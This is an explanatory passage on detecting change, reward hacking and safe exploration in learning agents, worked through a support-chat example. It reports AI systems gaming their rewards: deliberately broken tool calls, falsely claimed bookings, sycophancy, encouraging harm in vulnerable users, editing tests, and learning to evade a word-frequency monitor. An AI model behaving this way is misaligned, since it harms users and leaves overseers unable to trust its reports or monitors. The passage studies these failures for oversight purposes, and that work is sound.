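A support chat often takes several messages, and what the assistant does first affects what it can do next. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends forced exploration to such problems, known as Markov decision processes. It sets aside whole episodes for probing, in which the agent chooses every action uniformly at random. A company couldn't allow this for actions such as issuing refunds. The results go to the detector but not to the learner.

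DARLING keeps one reward history for each combination of state, action and step. For each combination, it also keeps a history of ones and zeros for every possible next state, recording whether that state followed. A task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps needs 800 reward histories and 16,000 transition histories. If any history triggers an alarm, DARLING clears them all and restarts the learner at the end of the episode. The restart also discards what the learner knew about topics that hadn't changed.

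Gerogiannis and colleagues measure performance by dynamic regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with using the best policy in every episode. For S states, A actions, H steps, T episodes and N changes, DARLING's regret is at most of order

√(S A H³ N T)

up to logarithmic factors. The square root has a simple explanation. A learner that restarts at every change faces N + 1 stable periods of about T/(N + 1) episodes each. If its regret in a stable period grows with the square root of the period's length, the total grows as (N + 1)√(T/(N + 1)), or √((N + 1)T). The researchers also prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret in the worst case.

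DARLING's guarantee depends on two main conditions. The first is reachability: random actions must lead to every state with at least some minimum probability p at each step. A given action in a given state then occurs in a probing episode with probability at least p/A, where A is the number of actions. If p is 5% and there are four actions, that probability can be as low as 1.25%, so 46 observations can take 3,680 probing episodes. If one chat in 100 is a probing episode, that means 368,000 chats, or about 37 days. Probing provides no data on a state that random behaviour never reaches, such as one that requires five correct answers in a row from the assistant.

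The second condition is that changes are far enough apart for DARLING to detect one and then collect enough new data to recognise the next. The company can't verify this from its logs, because DARLING may have missed a change that came too soon.

In experiments on ten simulated environments, DARLING earned more reward than the other methods in every scenario with abrupt changes, and it did well under gradual drift. The runs lasted 50,000 episodes and had up to 659 changes on average. Almost all of the runs violated the theorem's conditions, so they show that DARLING can work outside those conditions but don't test the guarantee.

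Gerogiannis and colleagues measured cumulative reward, which depends on the learner as well as the detector, so a high reward doesn't show that DARLING caught many changes. For the task with 20 states, DARLING's schedule would at first use only about one episode in 1,850 for probing. At that rate, a run of 50,000 episodes would supply about 270 observations for 800 reward histories, far too few for reliable detection.

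### The dispute over MASTER

DAL and DARLING are alternatives to MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER takes a learner with a proven regret bound in a stable world and restarts it when the observed rewards violate that bound. It doesn't test individual actions for change. According to Wei and Luo's analysis, MASTER achieves low regret without prior knowledge of how often or how much the world changes.

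Gerogiannis and colleagues make two criticisms of MASTER in the DARLING paper. The first is that, by their calculation, its tests can't trigger until at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes have passed in problems with finite tables of states and actions. At 10,000 chats a day, that would take about four trillion years. MASTER allows for chance by multiplying the learner's average regret bound by 6(log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of error. For 50,000 episodes and δ = 1/T, this factor is more than 2,000. Rewards have a fixed maximum, so even a complete collapse in reward can't exceed the allowance until the run is extremely long.

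The other criticism concerns the proof. MASTER divides time into blocks and uses random draws to decide when to start extra copies of the learner. A block ends early if a test triggers. One lemma uses the probability that a copy starts at a particular moment, given that the block is still running. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that this condition changes the probability, because the draws affect when the block ends, yet the proof uses the original value. They believe the error could invalidate the regret bound and doubt that it is easy to fix.

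This objection may be less damaging than it sounds. Whether a block is still running at a given moment depends on earlier events, and the draw for that moment is independent of them. A proof that conditions only on the past might therefore keep the original probability. It would still have to account for the learner's output at that moment, which the lemma also refers to and the draw can affect. The DAL paper repeats the claim of an error, but it comes from the same research group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

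The first criticism matters more to someone building a monitor. A regret bound describes how losses grow in very long runs, so it can be correct even if the detector never triggers in practice.

### How often to probe

Probing an action that really is worse means fewer problems get solved. Each handover to the understaffed team loses 0.2 solved problems on average, because the team solves 50% of cases and the assistant solves 70%. Waiting too long also loses solved problems. Once handovers have improved to 80%, each chat that the assistant keeps loses 0.1 on average. The table assumes one such improvement in a million chats and 46 probes to detect it. For simplicity, it counts every probe as a loss of 0.2, the higher figure from before the improvement.

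| Share of chats probed | Problems lost to probing | Chats before detection | Problems lost to delay | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 46,000 | 4,600 | 4,800 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 9,200 | 920 | 1,920 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 4,600 | 460 | 2,460 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 920 | 92 | 10,092 |

If a share α of chats are probes, the loss from probing is proportional to α and the loss from delay is proportional to 1/α. The total is lowest when the two losses are equal, which happens here when about 0.48% of chats are probes. Four times as many changes would justify probing twice as often, which is why DAL's schedule includes the square root of the number of restarts. If the assistant never probed and the improvement came halfway through, the company would lose 50,000 solved problems.

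The company can do better by varying the rate. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* that the detection delay depends on the agent's policy, and that the most rewarding policy may not be the most informative. In their inventory example, the fastest way to detect a change in demand is to keep the inventory full. This reveals how much customers want to buy, but the shop pays to store goods it may not sell.

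A two-threshold method uses the more informative policy only when the agent has some reason to suspect a change. When the detector's score passes the lower threshold, the agent switches to that policy. When the score passes the higher one, the detector raises an alarm. If the suspicion fades, the agent returns to its usual policy.

For example, the assistant could normally hand over 0.1% of chats and increase this to 1% when the CUSUM rises above 1.4, as it does after three solved handovers in a row. It would return to 0.1% when the CUSUM fell back to zero. While nothing has changed, false suspicions raise the average share of chats used as probes to about 0.15%. After the improvement, the alarm comes in under 10,000 chats on average, compared with about 30,000 at a steady 0.15%, because the extra probes come when they are most useful.

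This method still needs some ordinary probes to produce the first signs of a change. If the usual policy never hands over, the score never changes and the assistant never switches. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent has time to learn a good policy before the change, and their detector monitors only the average reward.

### Detection has a minimum price

Parikh and colleagues prove that an agent can't check for hidden changes without losing some reward. Until the agent tries an action it has been neglecting, its data look the same whether or not that action has changed. It therefore has to probe even when nothing has changed, and each probe of a worse action then loses reward. The expected loss is at least the loss from one probe times the expected number of probes.

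A standard result from information theory gives a minimum for that number. Suppose the company wants a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in handovers. Even when nothing has changed, it needs at least

[0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20)] / [0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2)] = 1.34 / 0.223

or about six probes on average, which lose 1.2 solved problems. This is cheap for one action, but a company that tests ten replies in each of 50 topics needs at least 3,000 probes, and it has to repeat them for as long as new changes remain possible.

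Parikh and colleagues recommend limiting this loss in advance. An operator chooses a sample of customers or machines, assigns the tested actions at random for a declared period, and leaves everyone else on the current policy. Before starting, the operator uses its current model to estimate the loss and checks that the estimate is within a set limit. For example, the support company could hand over a random 2% of chats for a week. Its model would predict 280 fewer solved problems from these 1,400 handovers.

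The budget limits only the predicted loss, so the actual loss can be higher if the model is wrong. If the human team had got worse and now solved only 20% of cases, the same test would lose 700 solved problems. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected excess is at most proportional to the model's errors and the number of cases tested, but the company doesn't know how large those errors are before it runs the test.

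Random assignment also makes the results easier to interpret. If the assistant chose which chats to hand over, it might pick the hardest ones, and handovers would look worse than they are. When every chat has the same 2% chance of being handed over, the average outcome of the tested chats is a fair estimate for all chats.

Parikh and colleagues compared these strategies in a simulation of vending machines, where the operator chose how much to stock. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, updating the model from ordinary sales without experiments worked best. When demand changed at many machines, running experiments earned the most in most scenarios, although a strategy that explored on all machines did better when the change was slowest.

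## When the agent itself changes what the feedback means

An agent that learns from feedback can also weaken that feedback through its own behaviour. The support assistant had no part in the chat window redesign, which happened on a single day, but suppose it sometimes ends a chat with "If I helped, please press Resolved." After this request, the share of customers who click rises from 90% to 95% among those whose problem was solved, and from 10% to 50% among those whose problem was not. The request increases clicks without solving any problems, so training makes it more common.

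| Share of chats with the request | Click rate | Solved among clicked chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 67.6% | 93.8% |
| 50% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| 100% | 81.5% | 81.6% |

The assistant solves 70% of problems in every row. But solving a problem raises the chance of a click by 80 percentage points without the request and only 45 with it, so the request gives the assistant less incentive to keep solving problems.

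This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that high reward usually goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the agent towards outputs that were rare when developers built the reward, where superficial features can dominate the score. Retraining the reward model alongside the agent doesn't always help, because both can develop the same blind spots.

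The request causes a composition change, because a click that follows a request was always weaker evidence, but it looks like a meaning shift in a log that records only topic and language. The assistant would cause a true meaning shift if months of requests taught customers to click out of habit, because a click on the same reply to the same question would then mean less.

### Why standard detectors struggle

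Standard change-point theory assumes that observations follow one distribution until a certain date and another afterwards, and that the agent influences neither the date nor the new distribution. A change caused by training usually has no such date. Suppose the request appears in one chat in 1,000 at first and each week of training doubles its odds. It then appears in 11% of chats after seven weeks, 51% after ten and 89% after thirteen.

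The CUSUM that detected the redesign after 46 audits is slow here. Its score rises on average only once more than 11.6% of clicked chats are unsolved, and the share takes about 68 days to reach that level. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the unsolved share starts to rise after about 50 days. The e-detectors' guarantee against false alarms still holds, but the formula for the detection delay no longer applies because the distribution keeps changing.

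A redesign might raise or lower the click rate, but training favours only changes that raise it. After about 47 days, the daily click rate is three standard deviations above its old level, and a monitor that checks only for drops will miss the change. The company should therefore treat an unexplained rise as a reason to audit. A better assistant would also get more clicks, so only the audits can show whether the assistant has improved or clicks have changed meaning.

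### How Cursor's coding agent avoided bad rewards

Cursor, which retrains its Tab model on programmers' responses, now does the same with Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests. It deploys the new version if the tests show no serious regression.

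In a live comparison, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and made dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely. It also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

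Discarding data can make failure look like progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Composer receives 600 easy tasks, of which it can solve 90%, and 400 hard ones, of which it can solve 30%. Each success earns 1 and each failure −1. If it tries them all, it solves 660 and earns 0.32 on average. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task and the pipeline discards those examples, it solves only 540, but the average over the remaining examples rises to 0.80. The company should monitor how many examples its pipeline discards, because that count would reveal the problem immediately.

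Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many questions. The share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

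Jackson and colleagues argue that live training raises the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to catch, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. But reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want, so this argument assumes the problem away. Users also can't complain about failures they don't notice. Cursor's experience is good evidence that monitoring can catch a hack, but the company can describe only the hacks it caught, so we don't know how many go unnoticed.

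The speed of retraining matters too. At 20 audits a day, the support company needs 2.3 days to detect a change as large as the redesign. An agent retrained every five hours would go through about 11 versions in that time.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

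The ratings were therefore a newly added reward, and OpenAI did not describe a change in the meaning of an existing one. A thumbs-up on a given answer may have meant the same as before, but the update changed how strongly training favoured answers that earn one.

Adding a useful signal can change which answer training reinforces. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone reinforces the candid answer, but if user ratings get more than about 29% of the total weight, it reinforces the flattering one, even though neither signal has changed.

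OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had added to training. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on such a test even if its answers are worse. The experts' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on the reward signal.

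The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The new weighting should help if users eventually tire of flattery. But if flattery changes what users want, they may stay satisfied, and relying on longer-term feedback could make the problem worse.

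### When influencing people earns reward

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* provides a formal model of this risk, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of a person's possible cognitive states, which include their preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in cognitive state θ evaluates that step. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function, but here the reward function depends on θ, so the same person may judge the same action differently after the agent has influenced them.

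In the simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | Nothing | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob judges each step by his preferences at the time, and the system adds up his judgements over H steps. Doing nothing scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Influencing Bob therefore scores higher than doing nothing when H is at least 3, even though he would have rejected it at the start.

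The paper compares eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence that makes people easier to please later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Influencing Bob even if there is only one step |
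| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holding people to their old views, or serving an old wish that leaves them unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The views the person would have developed without the system | Following that natural development, even where the system could help the person improve on it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how their views develop | Often doing nothing |
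| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait and other quick gains |
| Privileged reward | One set of views that the designers call correct | Whatever those views favour, including influence away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | Influence that all versions accept, or nothing if they disagree |

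In a second example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Most people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories, but the two examples have the same structure and numbers, so no general formula can distinguish them. Someone has to decide which preferences count, and monitoring can only provide evidence for that decision.

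Lengthening the period over which the system adds up rewards can make influencing people more or less rewarding. A longer horizon gives the system more ways to influence people and more time to make up for the reward it gives up at first. The paper proves that if permanently changing a person leads to a higher average reward than is otherwise possible, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon. But a longer horizon can also bring later losses into the total. For example, clickbait is worthwhile if only the next click counts, but not once the system accounts for the user's later loss of trust.

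Under the paper's definition, a system influences people if their reward functions develop differently than they would if it always did nothing. The support company can't observe customers without any assistant, but it could test for influence by keeping a random group on an older, frozen version and asking that group and a group using the newer version to rate the same replies every few months. If the ratings diverge, the newer assistant has probably influenced customers' standards, since an outside trend would affect both groups. The company needs about 1,560 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% approval with a two-sided 5% test.

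### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show how training on users' ratings could go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with a small, safety-trained chatbot that behaved well in almost all their tests, then repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings from language models playing users.

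In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of travelling, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. The claim of success resembles the support company's failed refunds, but an outside fault caused those, whereas training taught this chatbot to hide the failure.

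In another task, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Williams and colleagues made some of these users give good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. At 20 random audits a day, the support company would examine a chat from a group this size about once every two and a half days, so collecting 46 of these chats would take 115 days.

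The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety examples throughout training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests. Using other language models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

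These results show what training can do when some users reward harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how many real users reward it. The vulnerable users were also easier to target than they might be in practice, because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The GPT-4o update later provided evidence from deployment that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, and Composer's broken tool calls showed a deployed agent exploiting a gap in its feedback. Neither company reported that its model had singled out vulnerable users.

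### Finding when reward hacking began

Operators rarely know when a real agent started to exploit its reward, so they can't easily measure how well a detector works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment where the flaw is known. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as a judge and scores each answer against written criteria. The researchers added a second judge, which awarded an extra 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular habit, such as praising itself:

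training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, otherwise 0)

Researchers trained a small language model on instruction-following and health questions, and each run gave a bonus for one of four habits. Reward hacking emerged in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded habit was probably too rare for the model to discover in time.

To date the onset, Wang and colleagues measured two quantities at each training step and smoothed them over five steps: the average difference between the training reward and the ordinary score, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the habit. They paired each of three thresholds for the difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, they found the first step at which both quantities reached their thresholds. They took the most common of these steps as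 the official onset and the earliest and latest as its range.

This definition marks when the habit became common, not when quality began to fall. The difference in reward is 0.5 times the share of answers that received the bonus, so a threshold of 0.08 is reached when 16% of answers receive it. The ordinary score helps determine which answers count as top-scoring, but the definition doesn't require that score to fall. Quality did fall in the end. On the health benchmark, the model scored 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

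The researchers then tested whether detectors could find the onset from the training logs, without the separate scores. Their own detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, proposes a habit that may have spread, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it took hold. Two fixed monitors judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, making each check independently. One also had access to the training reward.

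| Task and rewarded habit | Onset, with range | Agent's date | Fixed monitor's date, without reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health, reassuring tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
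| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

Both fixed monitors missed the same three runs, so seeing the reward didn't help. A single polite or self-congratulatory answer may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only once such answers have spread. The agent also had the advantage of being able to examine as much of the log as it liked, while the fixed monitors saw only 48 answers per run.

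The agent worked on complete logs after training had finished, so the two dates it gave before the official onset don't mean that it would have given an early warning. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one artificial flaw, while real reward models may have many flaws that interact.

Habits that often accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. On the health questions, the reassuring tone was about equally common in good and bad answers and took hold at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers and didn't take hold until step 460. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that habits that often accompany good answers early on deserve particular attention. The support company could compare each month's highest-rated chats with those from a year earlier,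 look for phrases that have become more common, and audit the chats that contain them.

### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

A company that can detect reward hacking may want to penalise it during training. But the monitor's score is also a signal. If the target is whether the agent cheated, the score's meaning is the probability that the agent cheated, given that score. Training the agent to get low scores can change that probability, just as training for clicks changed what a click meant.

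Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested this in October 2026 with a language model that wrote programs and could often edit the tests meant to check them. Its instructions told it to pass by any means necessary. HackTrace, their monitor, reads the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes code, and estimates whether it is cheating. During training, the model received

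reward = R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passed and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the penalty.

Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing programs cheated. With the penalty weight λ at 2 or 10, only 1% to 5% did, and the share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. With λ at 0.5, 81% of passing programs still cheated after 120 training steps, because cheating can earn more than an honest failure unless λ is above 1. A cheat that passes and gets the highest monitor score earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure earns about 0.

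Another monitor, which judged programs by the frequency of their words, failed badly. Jiang and colleagues found that it initially had a 96% chance of scoring a cheating program higher than an honest one. After they trained the model for 240 steps with the monitor as a penalty, that chance had fallen to 14%, so the monitor usually scored the honest program higher. The model had learned to cheat with few comments in its code, and 339 of 344 cheating programs received scores below 0.5. Cheating rose to 46% of passing programs, but a HackTrace monitor kept out of this training still flagged 96% of the cheats.

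Jiang and colleagues conclude that if developers use a monitor's scores as a penalty, those scores must stay meaningful as the agent changes. A good result on old data can't show this. The company would need to check the monitor against fresh audits of each new version, including chats with low scores, because successfully hidden cheating gets low scores.

The monitor's training labels also need to count failed attempts to cheat as cheating. Some monitors in the study learned only from cheats that had succeeded. On problems with editable tests, they often gave failed attempts lower scores than honest work. Using such a monitor as a penalty would leave many failed attempts unpunished, and the agent could keep practising them until one worked.

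### Which measures to keep out of training

A company should keep some measures out of training. When the agent learned to fool the word-frequency monitor, only a monitor that training hadn't affected could reveal the cheating. The GPT-4o update supports the same policy, because the A/B tests shared a weakness with the new reward but the expert testers did not.

But a company that kept a good monitor out of training would know that its agent was cheating and still be teaching it to cheat. Without a penalty, most of the passing programs in Jiang and colleagues' experiments were cheats. HackTrace also remained accurate when the researchers used it as a penalty, as did a monitor based on the structure and contents of the code, which the model didn't learn to evade within 240 steps. Evasion was easy when the agent could change what the monitor read and still cheat, for example by leaving out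 comments. However, these experiments used one model and at most 360 training steps, so they don't show that either monitor would remain accurate through months of live training.

The company should penalise the agent using the monitor that seems hardest to fool, and keep a second monitor, based on different evidence, out of the reward. If the first starts detecting less cheating but the second doesn't, the agent may be learning to evade the first. It also makes sense to keep audits of the target out of the reward, because 20 results a day from 10,000 chats would add little to training. Auditors still need to look beyond the transcript, since a reply that persuades customers may also persuade auditors.

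Even a measure that is not part of the reward can lose its value if the company uses it to choose which versions to release. Suppose a check misses 4% of bad versions, and developers keep retraining until one passes. If every version is bad and the misses are independent, there is a 50% chance that one will pass within 17 attempts. At one version every five hours, 17 attempts take about three and a half days. The company should record how many versions each check has rejected, and audit a version more thoroughly if it passes after many failures.

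## Exploring safely while rewards and constraints change

An agent that keeps learning has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know well, and some of these can do harm before any detector raises an alarm. Safe exploration means trying a new action only when there is evidence, at a stated confidence level, that it will stay within a safety limit. Most methods assume that neither the limit nor how actions affect safety will change.

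Suppose the support company lets its assistant pay refunds without human approval, up to a limit that the company can set anywhere from $40 to $500. A higher limit solves more problems but attracts more wrongful claims. The company will accept an average loss from wrongful refunds of $0.50 per chat, or $5,000 a day. The safety margin at refund limit x is

c(x) = 0.50 − average loss per chat at limit x

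and a refund limit is safe if its margin is at least zero.

### Why safety needs its own measurement

The simplest safety rule is to keep the reward above a set minimum. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this rule in the original version of SafeOpt, an algorithm tested on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. The rule makes sense when low reward is itself the harm, such as when a user strongly dislikes a recommended film.

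It would not protect the support company. Customers who get a refund they don't deserve will still click "resolved", so an assistant that grants refunds too freely could have a high click rate while losing the company a lot of money. A 60% floor on the click rate would also have missed the redesign, because the rate was still 66% afterward.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, describe the same problem in robotics. An aggressive controller can perform well by following a path closely on average, yet still overshoot and exceed the limits on its control inputs. They extended SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints, each measured separately from performance, and used it to tune a quadrotor drone's controllers.

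### How SafeOpt finds new safe options

With a separate constraint, SafeOpt works as follows:

1. Model the reward and the safety margin with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) determines how closely the values at two options are related. After some measurements, it gives an expected value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every option, including untried ones.
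2. Calculate a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − √β σ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x) for each function. Choose β so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and keep the tightest bounds found so far.
3. Update the safe set. Add option x′ if some option x already in the set has a margin with l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. Here d is the distance between the options and L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance.
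4. Find the expanders, which are safe options whose upper bound on the margin is high enough that measuring them might add new options to the set.
5. Find the maximizers, which are safe options that might have the highest reward. Their upper bound on the reward is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
6. Try the most uncertain option among the expanders and maximizers, measure its reward and margin, and repeat.

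Suppose a large audit before launch shows that the margin at a $50 limit is between $0.30 and $0.40, and that each extra dollar on the limit reduces the margin by at most half a cent. The lower bound certifies every limit up to 50 + 0.30/0.005, or $110. If the true margin were $0.40, limits up to $130 would be safe, so the $50 limit is an expander.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds one that is nearly as good as the best it can reach safely. The best reachable option may not be the best overall. If refunds between $150 and $250 attracted fraud, but a bank checked every larger payment, the highest limits might be safe again. SafeOpt would never reach those limits, because it would have to cross the unsafe range first.

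The proof also assumes that the environment doesn't change. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has ever found, so its safe set can only grow. A limit certified as safe in January will still be certified in December, even if fraud has doubled.

### Letting old certificates expire

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt to rewards and constraints that change over time. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, adds time to the kernel, so that older measurements count less when estimating current values. In one experiment, the time part of the safety kernel was exp(−(t − t′)² / (2 × 15²)), so a measurement's correlation with the current value at the same option was 0.61 after 15 steps and 0.01 after 45.

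TVSafeOpt also uses an assumed limit, L(t), on how much any reward or margin can change between step t and the next. At each step, it updates the interval for each option:

new interval = (old interval, widened by L(t − 1) at both ends) ∩ (current Gaussian-process interval)

The lower bound can now fall, so the safe set can shrink. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops.

In the refund example, suppose the loss per chat can rise by at most $0.02 a day and the company makes no new measurements after the audit.

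| Days since the audit | Guaranteed margin at $50 | Highest certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.30 | $110 |
| 5 | $0.20 | $90 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $70 |
| 15 | $0 | $50 |
| 16 | Below zero | None |

The $50 limit stays certified for 0.30/0.02 = 15 days. TVSafeOpt would drop it one day earlier because its rule for the safe set subtracts an extra step of drift. When no limit is certified, the company can turn off automatic refunds until it audits again.

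This schedule depends entirely on the assumed $0.02 limit on drift. Suppose a new scam spreads overnight and cuts the margin from $0.30 to −$0.10, and the company loses $6,000 a day. The certificate is immediately void, but without a new measurement the company could go on trusting it for two weeks. If a new measurement gives an interval that doesn't overlap the old one even after widening, the company should treat that as an alarm, because it suggests that the assumed limit is wrong.

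Some changes have warning signs. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes LILAC+, which adapts its safety constraints to a predicted context, both for the policy as a whole and for individual actions. The company could similarly lower the refund limit before a holiday season in which fraud usually rises. But a scam that nobody has seen before is hard to predict.

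### The cost of staying safe

Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt in a simulation of three gas compressors. The algorithms had to divide the work among the compressors to keep the station's power use low as demand and operating conditions changed. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the region that was actually safe, and TVSafeOpt's total regret was 74.9% higher.

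These figures count unsafe decisions that each algorithm wrongly certified, whether or not it ever tried them. Some unsafe decisions remained after the 73.9% reduction, although the theorem implies that with high probability there should be none, so at least one of its assumptions probably failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the drift limits are hard to estimate in practice and offer a version that relies on the Gaussian process alone.

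Safety didn't always reduce performance. In a simpler artificial problem, where the safe region moved back and forth, TVSafeOpt had 77.3% less regret than SafeOpt. SafeOpt continued to treat its starting point as safe even when it wasn't.

TVSafeOpt's safety guarantee holds while the problem keeps changing, but its guarantee of a nearly optimal decision applies only once the problem stops changing. Even then, the decision is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only relative to those reachable with an extra margin equal to all the drift allowed so far. Suppose the true margin at $50 is $0.30 and the problem stops changing after 15 days of possible drift of up to $0.02 a day. The extra margin is then also $0.30, so the guarantee ensures nothing better than the original $50 limit.

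A stronger guarantee would be hard to obtain. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) notes that when the objective keeps changing, regret must generally grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds, even without safety constraints. The agent keeps losing some reward because its knowledge continually becomes outdated.

Safety measurements also go out of date, so averaging over more days reduces sampling error but relies on older data. Suppose 5% of chats end in a $40 refund, 10% of those refunds are wrongful, and the company audits 20 refunds a day. One day's audits give a one-sided 95% margin of error of about $0.22 on the loss per chat. Averaging over 20 days cuts this to $0.05, but those audits are on average 9.5 days old, and losses could have risen by $0.19 since then. Averaging over about five days is the best compromise,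 with a combined uncertainty of $0.14. If the true safety margin were $0.30, the company could typically certify only about $0.16 of it, even with constant auditing.

### When the agent can get stuck

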